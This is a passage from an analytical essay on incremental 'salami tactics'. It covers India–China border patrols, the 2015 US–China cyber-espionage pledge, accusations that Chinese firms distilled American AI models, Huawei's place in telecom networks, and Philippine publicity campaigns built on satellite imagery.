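Outsiders have had difficulty checking how complete this restoration is because neither government published the agreement's text when announcing it. Shiv Nadar University's *A Patrolling Agreement and Some Questions* (2024) noted that Indian officials avoided direct questions about what it covered. In December 2024 an Indian member of parliament asked whether patrols were back to their pre-2020 pattern everywhere. The government's reply, in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Recently Signed Border Agreements with China* (2024), said that patrolling and,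 where applicable, grazing would resume in Depsang and Demchok according to longstanding practice, but mentioned no other areas. The Wire reported that the government also said the earlier agreements, with their buffer zones, continued to apply.

Restoring the positions of April 2020 would not undo China's earlier moves. An official told Chadha that China had put up tents on the Indian side of a pass near Demchok a "couple of years" before 2020. If the agreement only removed what China added in 2020, those tents could remain. A defender who responds to each crisis by asking for a return to the position just before it may gradually accept the gains its rival made in earlier crises.

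### The border in 2026

The Pioneer's *China reduced LAC troop deployment in 2025, Defence Ministry says* (2026) reported a "significant reduction" in Chinese troops facing India, though China still had ten brigade-sized forces in areas along the Line of Actual Control and another ten in traditional training areas. In August 2026 the two governments agreed to seek early *delimitation*, the formal definition of a boundary, and to add two military hotlines, according to Hindustan Times' *India, China agree on early boundary delimitation push in new 8-point consensus* (2026).

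An agreed boundary would remove the overlapping claims that make small encroachments easy. But according to Bhat, critics object that the plan starts with the less contested middle of the border and the Sikkim stretch, and leaves the main disputes in the west and east unresolved.

The latest trouble has been in the eastern state of Arunachal Pradesh, which India governs and China claims. *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) reported that residents had seen Chinese troops and graffiti since July. In October the head of India's border police spoke of "ongoing" face-offs (MK, 2026, *ITBP Chief Confirms Ongoing China Face-Offs In Arunachal*). Unnamed sources then told IANS that he had not meant any specific incident. The state's chief minister, Pema Khandu, said that patrols from both sides sometimes crossed the line and called the episodes "transgression,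 not intrusion" (Sultan, 2026, *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs 'transgression, not intrusion'*).

By late November, after talks between senior commanders, a source told Bhattacharjya that "de-escalation was visible". Outlook India's *China Says India Border 'Generally Stable'* (2026) reported that China called the border "generally stable" while repeating that it did not recognise Arunachal Pradesh as Indian. Mehta's *'We Want To Take Our Land Back'* (2026) reported that in early December, villagers near Taksing alleged that Chinese troops had occupied their grazing grounds and stopped them from retrieving their yaks. Nobody has verified the allegation. If Chinese soldiers are staying on the pastures, they have gone beyond the brief crossings Khandu described and are doing what they did at Depsang in 2020.

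## Commercial cyber-espionage and the 2015 US–China agreement

Commercial cyber-espionage resembles salami tactics because each theft may be too small to be worth a dispute. For years, American officials and companies accused Chinese hackers, some of them soldiers, of stealing trade secrets on a huge scale. In September 2015, the US and Chinese governments promised not to steal secrets for commercial gain.

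If a thousand American firms each lost a design worth $5 million, the losses would total $5 billion, but no government would start a diplomatic crisis over any one of them. The victims also find it hard to act together. A firm may not notice the theft for years, because the thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. A firm that does notice may keep quiet to protect its share price or its sales in China.

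The victim also cannot undo the theft of commercial secrets. India was able to occupy a ridge and trade it for a lakeshore, but no government can make a competitor forget a stolen blueprint. In Maass's model, v is therefore close to zero, and the victim can only keep thieves out or punish them afterwards.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, describes repeated intrusions at a US software company. A group of hackers broke into the company in December 2012, came back in 2014 and packaged up data on navigation projects, and returned in early 2016 to look at files on the same work. FireEye suspected that the groups it tracked were based in China or served Chinese interests, but they included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. It often could not tell which of them were acting on government orders, so Beijing could plausibly deny involvement.

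### Counting the losses

The best-known estimate comes from a private American commission led by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China. In 2013 the commission put yearly American losses from all intellectual property theft at over $300 billion, and blamed China for 50 to 80 per cent of the problem. But this total includes counterfeit goods and pirated software as well as hacking. The commission's 2017 update gave a range of $225 billion to $600 billion. Almost all of the spread came from assuming, without counting actual thefts, that stolen trade secrets cost between 1 and 3 per cent of national output.

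The Center for Strategic and International Studies, working with the security company McAfee, estimated in 2013 that cybercrime and cyber-espionage together cost the United States $24 billion to $120 billion a year. That range includes losses to ordinary criminals.

Losses from commercial espionage are hard to estimate because a secret has no fixed price. A stolen jet-engine design may have cost billions to develop but be worth little to a thief who lacks the engineers to use it. The losses were probably large enough to matter, but these estimates can't show whether any policy reduced them.

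### Two years of pressure

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report attributing years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. China called the accusation unfounded. President Barack Obama was preparing to raise the subject with Xi Jinping at a summit that June when Edward Snowden's leaks drew attention to American surveillance. A Chinese state newspaper accused the United States of hypocrisy.

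Washington replied that it accepted spying for national security, but that it did not steal secrets to help its companies and China should not either. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, its first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but the charges made the accusation much more specific. That August, prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of designs for American military aircraft. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

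On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the assets of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks, and of companies that knowingly used stolen trade secrets. By late August American newspapers were reporting that officials had begun preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. On 16 September, about a week before Xi's state visit, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. He also said publicly that he was preparing measures that would strain relations if the two sides did not settle the matter.

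### What each side promised

The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (25 September 2015) gives the exact terms. Each government promised not to conduct or "knowingly support" the theft by computer of trade secrets or other confidential business information to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. They also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity, review those responses at ministerial meetings twice a year, and set up a hotline for disputes about the requests.

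The promise did not cover espionage for national security. China could still try to steal a fighter design from an American manufacturer for its air force, and the United States could still hack a Chinese company to learn about China's army. The promise also did not cover theft by employees, unless they used computers to carry it out, or hacking that a government merely failed to prevent.

The two leaders described the promise slightly differently at their joint press conference, recorded in the Obama administration's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Obama described it as covering only theft for commercial advantage, while Xi, speaking through an interpreter, said only that neither government would engage in online theft of intellectual property. According to Obama, Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people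 in China. Obama accepted this, but kept the option of sanctions and said he would watch whether actions followed.

The promise was hard to check because it depended on the thief's purpose. Navigation software, for example, can guide both missiles and delivery vans. FireEye acknowledged that it often could not classify such thefts without knowing who ultimately used the data.

### Fewer intrusions, but since 2014

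FireEye studied 72 groups and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 into American networks. More than 70 of the break-ins were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word.

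But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. The agreement cannot have caused either fall, though it may have helped keep the numbers low.

The threat of sanctions also came too late to explain the start of the decline, since Obama's order followed it by almost a year. The order can explain only the later part of the fall and China's willingness to sign. The indictment of the five officers fits the start much better, because it came only weeks earlier. FireEye also gave some credit to public exposure, but it had an interest in doing so because it owned the company that had published the most famous exposure.

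Chinese domestic politics could also explain the decline. Xi had been running an anti-corruption campaign since early 2013, partly against officials who used state resources for their own ends, which could include officers hacking for private clients. He also took personal charge of a new body for internet security in February 2014. The largest military reorganisation came on 31 December 2015, about eighteen months after the decline began, so it could have helped to keep the numbers down but could not have caused the initial fall.

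Hackers may also have learned to hide better. FireEye could count only what it detected, mostly on its customers' networks, and one group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014. But FireEye saw no coordinated change in methods, and concealment could explain the whole decline only if dozens of groups had improved at about the same time.

Some hacking groups changed their targets. One that had breached several American victims through 2014 then apparently stopped attacking American organisations and moved on to others in Taiwan, India and Japan, though it still used American servers as a base. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky said that another group had stopped attacking the American energy sector and turned to Russian government targets, according to Gadgets 360's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016). A purge of corrupt officers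 does not obviously explain why hackers would switch from American to Russian victims. The most likely explanation is that Beijing was already tightening control of its hackers for its own reasons, and American pressure made American companies a less attractive target.

### Accusations of a broken promise

By 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of violating the agreement. In March the US Trade Representative reported that China was still breaking into American commercial networks, and in November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it accused of working with China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors said the hackers had broken into companies that manage computer systems for other businesses, so that one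 intrusion could expose many clients. China denied the accusations.

Prosecutors dated that campaign to 2014. If they were right, some of the theft continued while FireEye's counts were falling, which supports the concealment explanation. The campaign also suggests that civilian intelligence took over some of the work of the army units that Washington had exposed.

Chinese intrusions remain a concern in 2026, and not only for commercial reasons. In August, the FBI and NSA's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) warned of a group whose targets, judging by the title, fall largely outside the 2015 promise. China could spy on an army or prepare to disrupt a power grid without breaking that promise.

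### Copying AI models

The largest current dispute over commercial secrets concerns artificial intelligence, and some of it involves traditional theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two China-based companies. The judge later threw out the economic espionage counts, which require a link to a foreign government, and sentenced him to a year in prison. Prosecutors are appealing the decision to drop those counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up and four other Chinese companies, according to an Associated Press report, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

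Most of the recent accusations concern *distillation*, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The American company Anthropic says that Chinese competitors are using fake accounts to distil its model, Claude, which it does not sell in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three firms of using about 24,000 such accounts. It later accused Alibaba of using another 25,000 between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

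| Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |

Distillation resembles salami tactics even more closely than hacking does. A single request for help with data analysis is an ordinary sale, and Anthropic recognised the campaigns only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests. Anthropic says it traced some accounts through technical records that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of widespread distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

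That month the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six Chinese firms and called distillation the core of their AI development, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or combined separate campaigns. Anthropic's numbers don't show how much copying contributed to the Chinese firms' progress, a limitation that EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out.

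The accused firms have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chinese state media published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). China's commerce ministry has defended the firms, calling the agencies' allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). It had earlier said, in July, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Asharq Al-Awsat, *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*, 2026).

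The technique is common, as both the ministry and Anthropic say, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts, which would break Anthropic's terms of service even if the technique were harmless. The 2015 promise may not cover such conduct, because the firms were buying answers from a commercial service, which is not obviously theft, and a government may know of a campaign without supporting it.

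### Why a deal was possible in 2015

The 2015 agreement prohibited a narrow category of conduct that Washington said it did not engage in, so the United States gave up nothing it valued. China had always denied the thefts and could sign without admitting to them. Distillation has no comparable category to prohibit, because a general ban would also apply to American companies that use the technique, and a ban on fake accounts would leave both governments arguing over who was behind them.

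Attribution had also improved by 2015. American prosecutors could name individual officers as well as a country, which made blanket denials less convincing. Anthropic claims similar precision about the Chinese laboratories, but it has tied the accounts to companies and not to the Chinese state, which would have to sign any agreement.

Finally, Washington could credibly threaten sanctions on a few Chinese companies, because they would have cost the United States far less than a trade war. Xi could avoid them by making a promise, and his visit set the deadline that Schelling thought compellence needed. The threat became less useful after the visit. In 2018 Washington imposed broad tariffs on China, partly over technology theft, and China was then unlikely to escape them by limiting its hacking alone.

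American threats over distillation have been less credible. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the administration had still not blacklisted any Chinese AI developer over distillation.

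American companies have had more success with denial. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that their safeguards against copying have helped to delay the next flagship model of Z.AI, one of the six firms that the agencies named. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and could delay the model further. But the rule limits computing power whether or not a company copies American models, so it gives Chinese firms little reason to stop copying.

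## Huawei's place in telecommunications networks

Unlike a stolen blueprint, a base station can be removed, so the main obstacle to reversing a rival's gains in telephone networks is expense. Huawei, which the former army engineer Ren Zhengfei founded in Shenzhen in 1987, became the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment by winning over one operator at a time. By the time most Western governments decided that its growth was dangerous, their countries' operators depended on its equipment.

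### How a supplier becomes hard to replace

Huawei won many of its early foreign customers on price. Small American carriers bought cheap equipment from Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE, according to The Verge. The state-owned China Development Bank also offered Huawei's customers a credit line of $10 billion in 2004 and raised it to $30 billion in 2009. Swedish and Finnish export-credit agencies support the customers of Ericsson and Nokia, Huawei's main European competitors, so such help is normal in the industry. Critics object, however, to the scale of China's support.

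Each operator compared bids for its own network, and none had to consider how much of the country's telecom equipment would end up coming from one company.

5G then made it harder for operators to leave Huawei. Most early 5G networks run on top of 4G ones, so the new base stations have to work closely with the old, and equipment from different makers often works together badly. As a made-up example, Huawei might charge €60,000 to add 5G to a site, and a competitor €80,000. If the site already has Huawei's 4G equipment, the competitor must replace that too, for another €40,000. The gap grows from €20,000 to €60,000, so Huawei could almost double its price and still be cheaper.

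The disadvantage shrinks when the 4G equipment is due for replacement anyway. Huawei had built two of Denmark's three 4G networks, and both operators switched to other suppliers when they moved to 5G. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has long argued against Chinese suppliers, says many operators have switched suppliers without higher costs or delays.

### The core and the radio access network

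The *core* of a mobile network consists of the central computers that identify subscribers and route their calls and data. The *radio access network* is made up of the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the core.

A supplier of core network equipment could allegedly, on Beijing's orders, copy traffic or cut off service across a whole country. Sabotaging one base station would affect only the phones nearby, but operators control their base stations through central management software, and anyone able to tamper with that software might switch off thousands at once. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) describes the European Union's concern that a foreign government could make a supplier disrupt a service or hide vulnerabilities in a product.

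Governments have disagreed about whether keeping Huawei out of the core is enough. Australia effectively barred it from all parts of 5G in 2018, arguing that the new technology would move sensitive functions from the core towards the antennas. British security officials thought they could still keep the core separate from the rest of the network.

### Britain changes its mind

In 2005 BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, chose Huawei as one of the suppliers for a complete overhaul of its network. The British manufacturer Marconi won none of the main contracts and within a year had sold most of its business to Ericsson, leaving Britain with one fewer supplier.

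In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its products for weaknesses. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised officials for not telling ministers about Huawei's contract with BT until 2006, a year after BT signed it. The committee also objected that Huawei employed the people checking its equipment. The government then set up a board to oversee the centre. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, which British security officials attributed to poor workmanship rather than interference by the Chinese state.

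In January 2020 the British government tried to limit its dependence on Huawei without ending it. It kept the company out of the core and other sensitive parts of 5G, and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Huawei would have had to redesign its products around other components, and British security officials no longer thought they could manage the risk, as Baker McKenzie explains. On 14 July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

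The digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, said the decisions on Huawei could delay 5G by two to three years and add up to £2 billion to its cost. He blamed a "global market failure" that had left countries "dangerously reliant on too few vendors", The Canary reported. A Huawei spokesman said the ban would push up bills and put Britain in the "digital slow lane", according to Telecoms Tech News (2020).

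Britain spent ten years inspecting Huawei's equipment, then banned it because of a decision in Washington. The inspectors had not found a Chinese back door. Critics of Huawei could reply that inspectors might miss one, and that a later software update could add one.

### Paying for removal in America

The largest American carriers had mostly avoided Huawei, so the US "rip and replace" removal programme mainly involves small carriers. In September 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimated the bill at $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. The FCC later approved costs of $4.98 billion. At first it could pay only about 40 per cent of that, and many carriers lacked the money to finish the work.

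Congress closed the funding gap in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow $3.08 billion. The agency has since repaid the loan with proceeds from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

Progress then became much faster. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) says carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects by mid-June 2026. The figure in the previous report, six months earlier, was 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). But most carriers were supposed to finish by 8 May, and the FCC gave extensions to most of those that had not. Neenan's *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (2026) reported in September that the FCC had recently granted more.

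Money is no longer the main obstacle. About 35 per cent of the carriers that sent the FCC an update reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 per cent six months earlier. Others lacked workers, lost time to bad weather or waited for permits to work on federal land.

### Germany's slower timetable

Huawei is much more important in Germany, where about 58 per cent of mobile sites still use its 5G radio equipment, according to Strand Consult's *Fact-Check*. In July 2024 the government agreed contracts with the three established operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators must remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026 and replace critical functions of the Chinese management software by the end of 2029.

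The first deadline required little change because, according to heise online's *5G networks*, Huawei already had hardly any role in the three companies' core networks and ZTE had none. Deutsche Telekom says its core network is free of Chinese suppliers.

The second deadline leaves the antennas and base stations in place. Deutsche Telekom is helping to develop new software to control them. The new software should make it harder to switch off many stations at once, and it is far cheaper than replacing tens of thousands of them. But the operators would still depend on Huawei for spare parts, and perhaps for the software inside each station.

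Germany has therefore nearly met its first target while keeping most of its Huawei equipment, whereas the United States has missed its deadline for a more thorough removal.

### Europe's unfinished law

The European Union has had voluntary guidance on risky 5G suppliers since 2020, but governments have applied it unevenly. Strand Consult estimates that about 30 of the EU's roughly 100 5G networks still get between 35 and 100 per cent of their radio equipment from suppliers it considers high-risk.

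On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' components from the key parts of mobile networks within 36 months of the EU publishing its list of those suppliers, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). German operators might then have to replace hardware that their 2024 contracts let them keep.

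National governments have resisted parts of the plan. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reported that several questioned whether the EU had the legal power to act. They also proposed a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. The European Parliament favoured a two-year deadline and Spain a four-year one, judging by El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026).

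In late November the governments reportedly dropped a provision that would have let the EU name whole countries as cybersecurity risks, because they feared economic retaliation from China. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, reported that they kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment. The EU could therefore still exclude Huawei by name. Though limited, the concession shows how the prospect of Chinese retaliation can soften even a rule about a government's own networks.

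### Commerce or strategy?

Few of Huawei's contracts seemed worth a diplomatic quarrel, but together they gave it a strong position in telecommunications networks. Maass's definition of salami tactics requires a policy of faits accomplis, so this accumulation of contracts alone does not meet it.

Huawei expanded with the consent of telecommunications operators, which invited bids, compared prices and signed contracts. Their governments could have forbidden the purchases. British ministers learned of the BT contract as a fait accompli, but this was because their own officials had not told them, and Beijing had no part in that.

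Whether China had a plan is disputed. Those who think it did point to the state bank's credit and to a 2017 Chinese law that requires organisations to assist the country's intelligence services. Huawei says its employees own it. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that when Germany announced its contracts, the company said there was no evidence that its technology posed a threat and no plausible scenario in which it would. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) objects that the EU's idea of "non-technical risk" is subjective and arbitrary.

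Some analysts treat the matter as ordinary commercial competition. GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), a study that seven European operator groups paid for, models the exclusion of Chinese suppliers much as a regulator would model a merger. It forecasts that mobile equipment prices would rise by 24 per cent because the remaining companies would face less competition. Strand Consult rejects that forecast, but it also gives a commercial explanation for the shrinking market, attributing the fall in the number of major radio equipment suppliers, from more than twenty to a handful over two decades, mainly to operators' purchasing decisions.

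Critics fear what Beijing might order Huawei to do in a future crisis. Huawei's record cannot settle the argument, because a company that has never sabotaged a customer might still have to obey. No inspection could clear Huawei for the same reason, so its complaint that it cannot disprove the charge is fair.

On the public evidence, commercial ambition and generous state support explain Huawei's sales well enough, so "salami tactics" is the wrong name for them. The term better describes the defenders' experience, because governments approved or ignored a series of small purchases, each of which raised the cost of replacing Huawei later.

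### What waiting costs

European estimates of that cost vary widely, partly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Replacing equipment in mobile networks | About €10–13 billion over three years |
| GSMA Intelligence | Replacing equipment in mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40 billion, including €16–22 billion for mobile |
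| KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU | Wider losses to telecoms operators and related activities | About €57 billion over five years |

The Commission's figures come from CybersecAsia. GSMA Intelligence also counted fixed networks and the transport networks that carry traffic between sites, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the midpoints of the first two estimates. The study extrapolates from data supplied by the seven operator groups, which have an interest in a high figure. It leaves out the value of equipment that operators would write off early. But according to the study, operators already plan to invest nearly €42 billion in the affected kinds of equipment between 2027 and 2030, so they would probably have spent some of the replacement money anyway.

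Strand Consult estimates that replacing Huawei's 5G radio equipment at about 46,000 sites in Germany alone would cost roughly €50,000 per site. That comes to €2.3 billion, slightly less than its published total of €2.5 billion. At €50,000 per site, every 1,000 sites that operators equipped with Huawei after the first warnings added about €50 million to the cost of replacement.

The longer a government waits to ban new purchases of Huawei equipment, the more operators install and the more it costs to remove later. Once purchases are banned, allowing years for removal lowers the cost, because operators can replace much of the old equipment when it wears out. In July 2020 BT said that full removal by 2027 would still fit within the £500 million it had budgeted for the 35 per cent cap. American carriers had a year to remove equipment once full funding arrived, and reported rising prices and more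 competition for equipment and services as the deadline approached.

The cheapest policy is therefore to ban new purchases early and allow a long period for removal. But this leaves the suspect equipment running for years, which is hard to defend if the government believes the danger is immediate. Germany's plan to replace the management software first is one way to reduce the danger in the meantime.

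## Exposing small steps with satellite images and publicity

Governments often notice small steps only after they have become expensive to undo, as Britain did with Huawei. Some officials and researchers therefore look for them early and publish photographs, video and ship tracks as evidence. SeaLight, an American project that monitors Chinese ships, calls this "assertive transparency". *Assertive Transparency* (Powell and Goirigolzarri, 2023) lists three aims: to rally the public at home, win foreign support and damage the other side's reputation. Jeffrey Ordaniel, who heads the We Protect Our Seas Foundation in the Philippines, adds a legal aim, which is to show through public objection that a state has not accepted its rival's claim.

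Publicity also makes it harder to call a trespass an accident and easier to see separate steps as a series. In Maass's terms, it can raise the defender's fear of further losses (xR) and the punishment the attacker suffers (u). By itself, it does not change the chance of reversing a step (v).

Late in a campaign, publicity is useful mainly because it can bring the defender help. In the earlier example of ten slices, the defender gave up after four failures because fighting for the remaining 12 would cost 4 and save an expected 3.6. That defender would learn nothing new from a photograph of the fifth slice. But if the photograph attracted allies who cut the cost of resisting to 3, fighting would be worthwhile again.

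### What satellites and ship signals can show

*Optical* satellites take ordinary photographs, which require daylight and a clear sky. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, the American company Vantor has satellites that can pick out an object the size of a cutting board, and commercial satellites together could photograph any place on Earth every few hours. *Radar* satellites send down radio pulses and record the echoes, so they also work at night and through cloud, but their images are harder to read.

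Researchers track ships mainly through the identification signals that crews broadcast. Satellites can detect a ship that is not transmitting, as they did near Scarborough Shoal in May 2026, but if no satellite passes overhead at the right moment, the ship may leave no public trace.

Small objects are also hard to see from space. When the Philippine coast guard published photographs of two Chinese buoys at Scarborough in October 2025, AMTI could match the larger one to a satellite image taken two days later, but the other was only about three metres across. In late May 2026 Vantor's images showed a possible raft at the lagoon's entrance that had gone by 1 June, according to Reuters' *Satellite images show suspected structure at disputed South China Sea atoll* (2026). It is unclear whether this was the platform that Manila protested about, which floated in the middle of the lagoon until mid-June.

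Governments can also restrict what the companies sell. *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (Kruczek 2026) reports that in April 2026 the American company Planet Labs told customers it would indefinitely withhold images of the Middle East at Washington's request. A small country that relies on American satellites could lose its evidence if Washington wanted to keep a dispute quiet.

### Island-building in full view

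The Center for Strategic and International Studies launched the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) in November 2014. According to AMTI, only four of China's reefs in the Spratlys had begun to look like islands by then. AMTI published before-and-after images in February 2015, a month after large-scale work began at Mischief Reef, so anyone could follow the rest of the construction there.

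The images made official denials risky. The Japan Times (2017) reported in February that AMTI pictures showed eight buildings, apparently meant for anti-aircraft missiles, on each of China's three largest Spratly outposts. That August, the Chinese and Philippine foreign ministers both said China had stopped reclaiming land. Inquirer's *China island-building still on* reported that AMTI responded with days-old images of work on two islands in the Paracels, farther north. AMTI's *Island Tracker* covers more than 90 outposts belonging to five claimants, including China's rivals, which makes the initiative harder to dismiss as a campaign against China alone.

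Publishing satellite images did not stop China's dredging. China covered half of Mischief Reef while the images were coming out, and in October 2025 it began its first large island since 2017, at Antelope Reef in the Paracels. AMTI's *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island in the South China* (2026) measured about 1,490 acres of new land there, nearly as much as the 1,504 acres at Mischief. China has held the Paracels since 1974 and probably expected little resistance there. It has not built at Scarborough, where it has more reason to fear a response, although satellites can photograph both places equally well.

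### The Philippine campaign

In February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship pointed a laser at a Philippine one near Second Thomas Shoal. A few Filipino marines live at the shoal on the *Sierra Madre*, a rusting warship that the Philippines ran aground there in 1999. The government of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. began to publicise such incidents regularly. Ibarra and Arugay (2024), two political scientists at the University of the Philippines, give the fullest assessment of the campaign's first year. A security official said at a seminar they attended that the campaign drew on the army's press work during the 2017 siege of Marawi, a southern city that Islamist militants had seized.

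An older precedent dates from March 2014, when Chinese ships turned back a supply mission to the *Sierra Madre*. Manila held a press conference, then tried again a few weeks later with journalists aboard, and the second mission got through.

The coast guard now takes reporters on its ships and aircraft and releases its own photographs and video. Officials hesitated at first to involve the media, according to ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore. They have never fully agreed on how much to reveal. The National Security Council calls the policy "measured" transparency, while the coast guard calls it "assertive".

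SeaLight supports the campaign from outside by posting ship movements and satellite images online and grouping incidents into patterns. Raymond Powell, a retired US Air Force colonel, founded it with help from a centre at Stanford University. In *Written Testimony of Raymond M. Powell* (2025), he told a US Senate subcommittee that China usually sends nominally civilian vessels first, follows them with militia and coast guard ships, and later adds structures and administrative rules. Such patterns help people recognise an early step, but they can also make a series of steps look more planned than it was. Chubb's data suggested that China had a standing aim and pursued it as opportunities arose, without a timetable.

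Publishing quickly risks false alarms. In October 2025, the coast guard reported debris on Scarborough's eastern tip along with the two buoys. Within a week, according to AMTI, the Philippine navy identified the debris as the remains of Philippine structures from the 1980s or 1990s.

### Results since 2023

Foreign support for Manila has grown. Ibarra and Arugay found that Vietnam, South Korea, India and several European countries, which had been hesitant after the 2016 award, now openly sided with Manila. The Diplomat's *The Philippines Should Take Note* (2024) lists defence agreements with the United States, Japan, France, Germany and Vietnam. The publicity campaign probably helped, since governments find it easier to condemn something their voters have watched. But Chinese conduct also became rougher in the same period, and Marcos was already moving closer to Washington. Most of South-East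 Asia remained cautious.

Most Filipinos support the policy. In a September 2025 Pulse Asia survey commissioned by Ordaniel's foundation, 94 per cent of respondents wanted the government to keep exposing Chinese behaviour. Manila Bulletin's *PCG welcomes Pulse Asia poll showing 68 percent of Filipinos backing transparency* (2026) reported a lower figure the following March, though the questions may have differed. Surveys under Duterte had already found support for a firmer line, so the campaign may have followed public opinion as much as it shaped it.

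There is much less evidence that publicity has restrained China. Ibarra and Arugay report that Manila completed nearly all supply missions to its outposts, but that major incidents at Second Thomas Shoal increased substantially after the campaign began. At Scarborough, Chinese coast guard ship-days doubled in 2025 and rose again in 2026. In August 2025, a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to a Philippine patrol aircraft carrying journalists. The Diplomat's *China’s Pushback Against the Philippines’ Maritime Strategy* (2025) concluded that Beijing was accelerating. These trends don't prove that publicity made China more aggressive, because Chinese patrols had been growing since 2007 and the Philippines was also sending more ships.

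The coast guard's spokesman, Jay Tarriela, claimed a more direct effect in BenarNews' *Manila embarks on ‘name and shame’ strategy to counter Beijing*, saying that whenever Manila publicised a swarm of militia boats, China could be expected to withdraw them. The apparent effect may be partly due to chance. If the number of boats at a reef varies between 10 and 50 and the coast guard calls the press when it reaches 50, the next count will probably be lower even if publicity has no effect. A fair test would compare swarms of similar size that Manila did and did not publicise.

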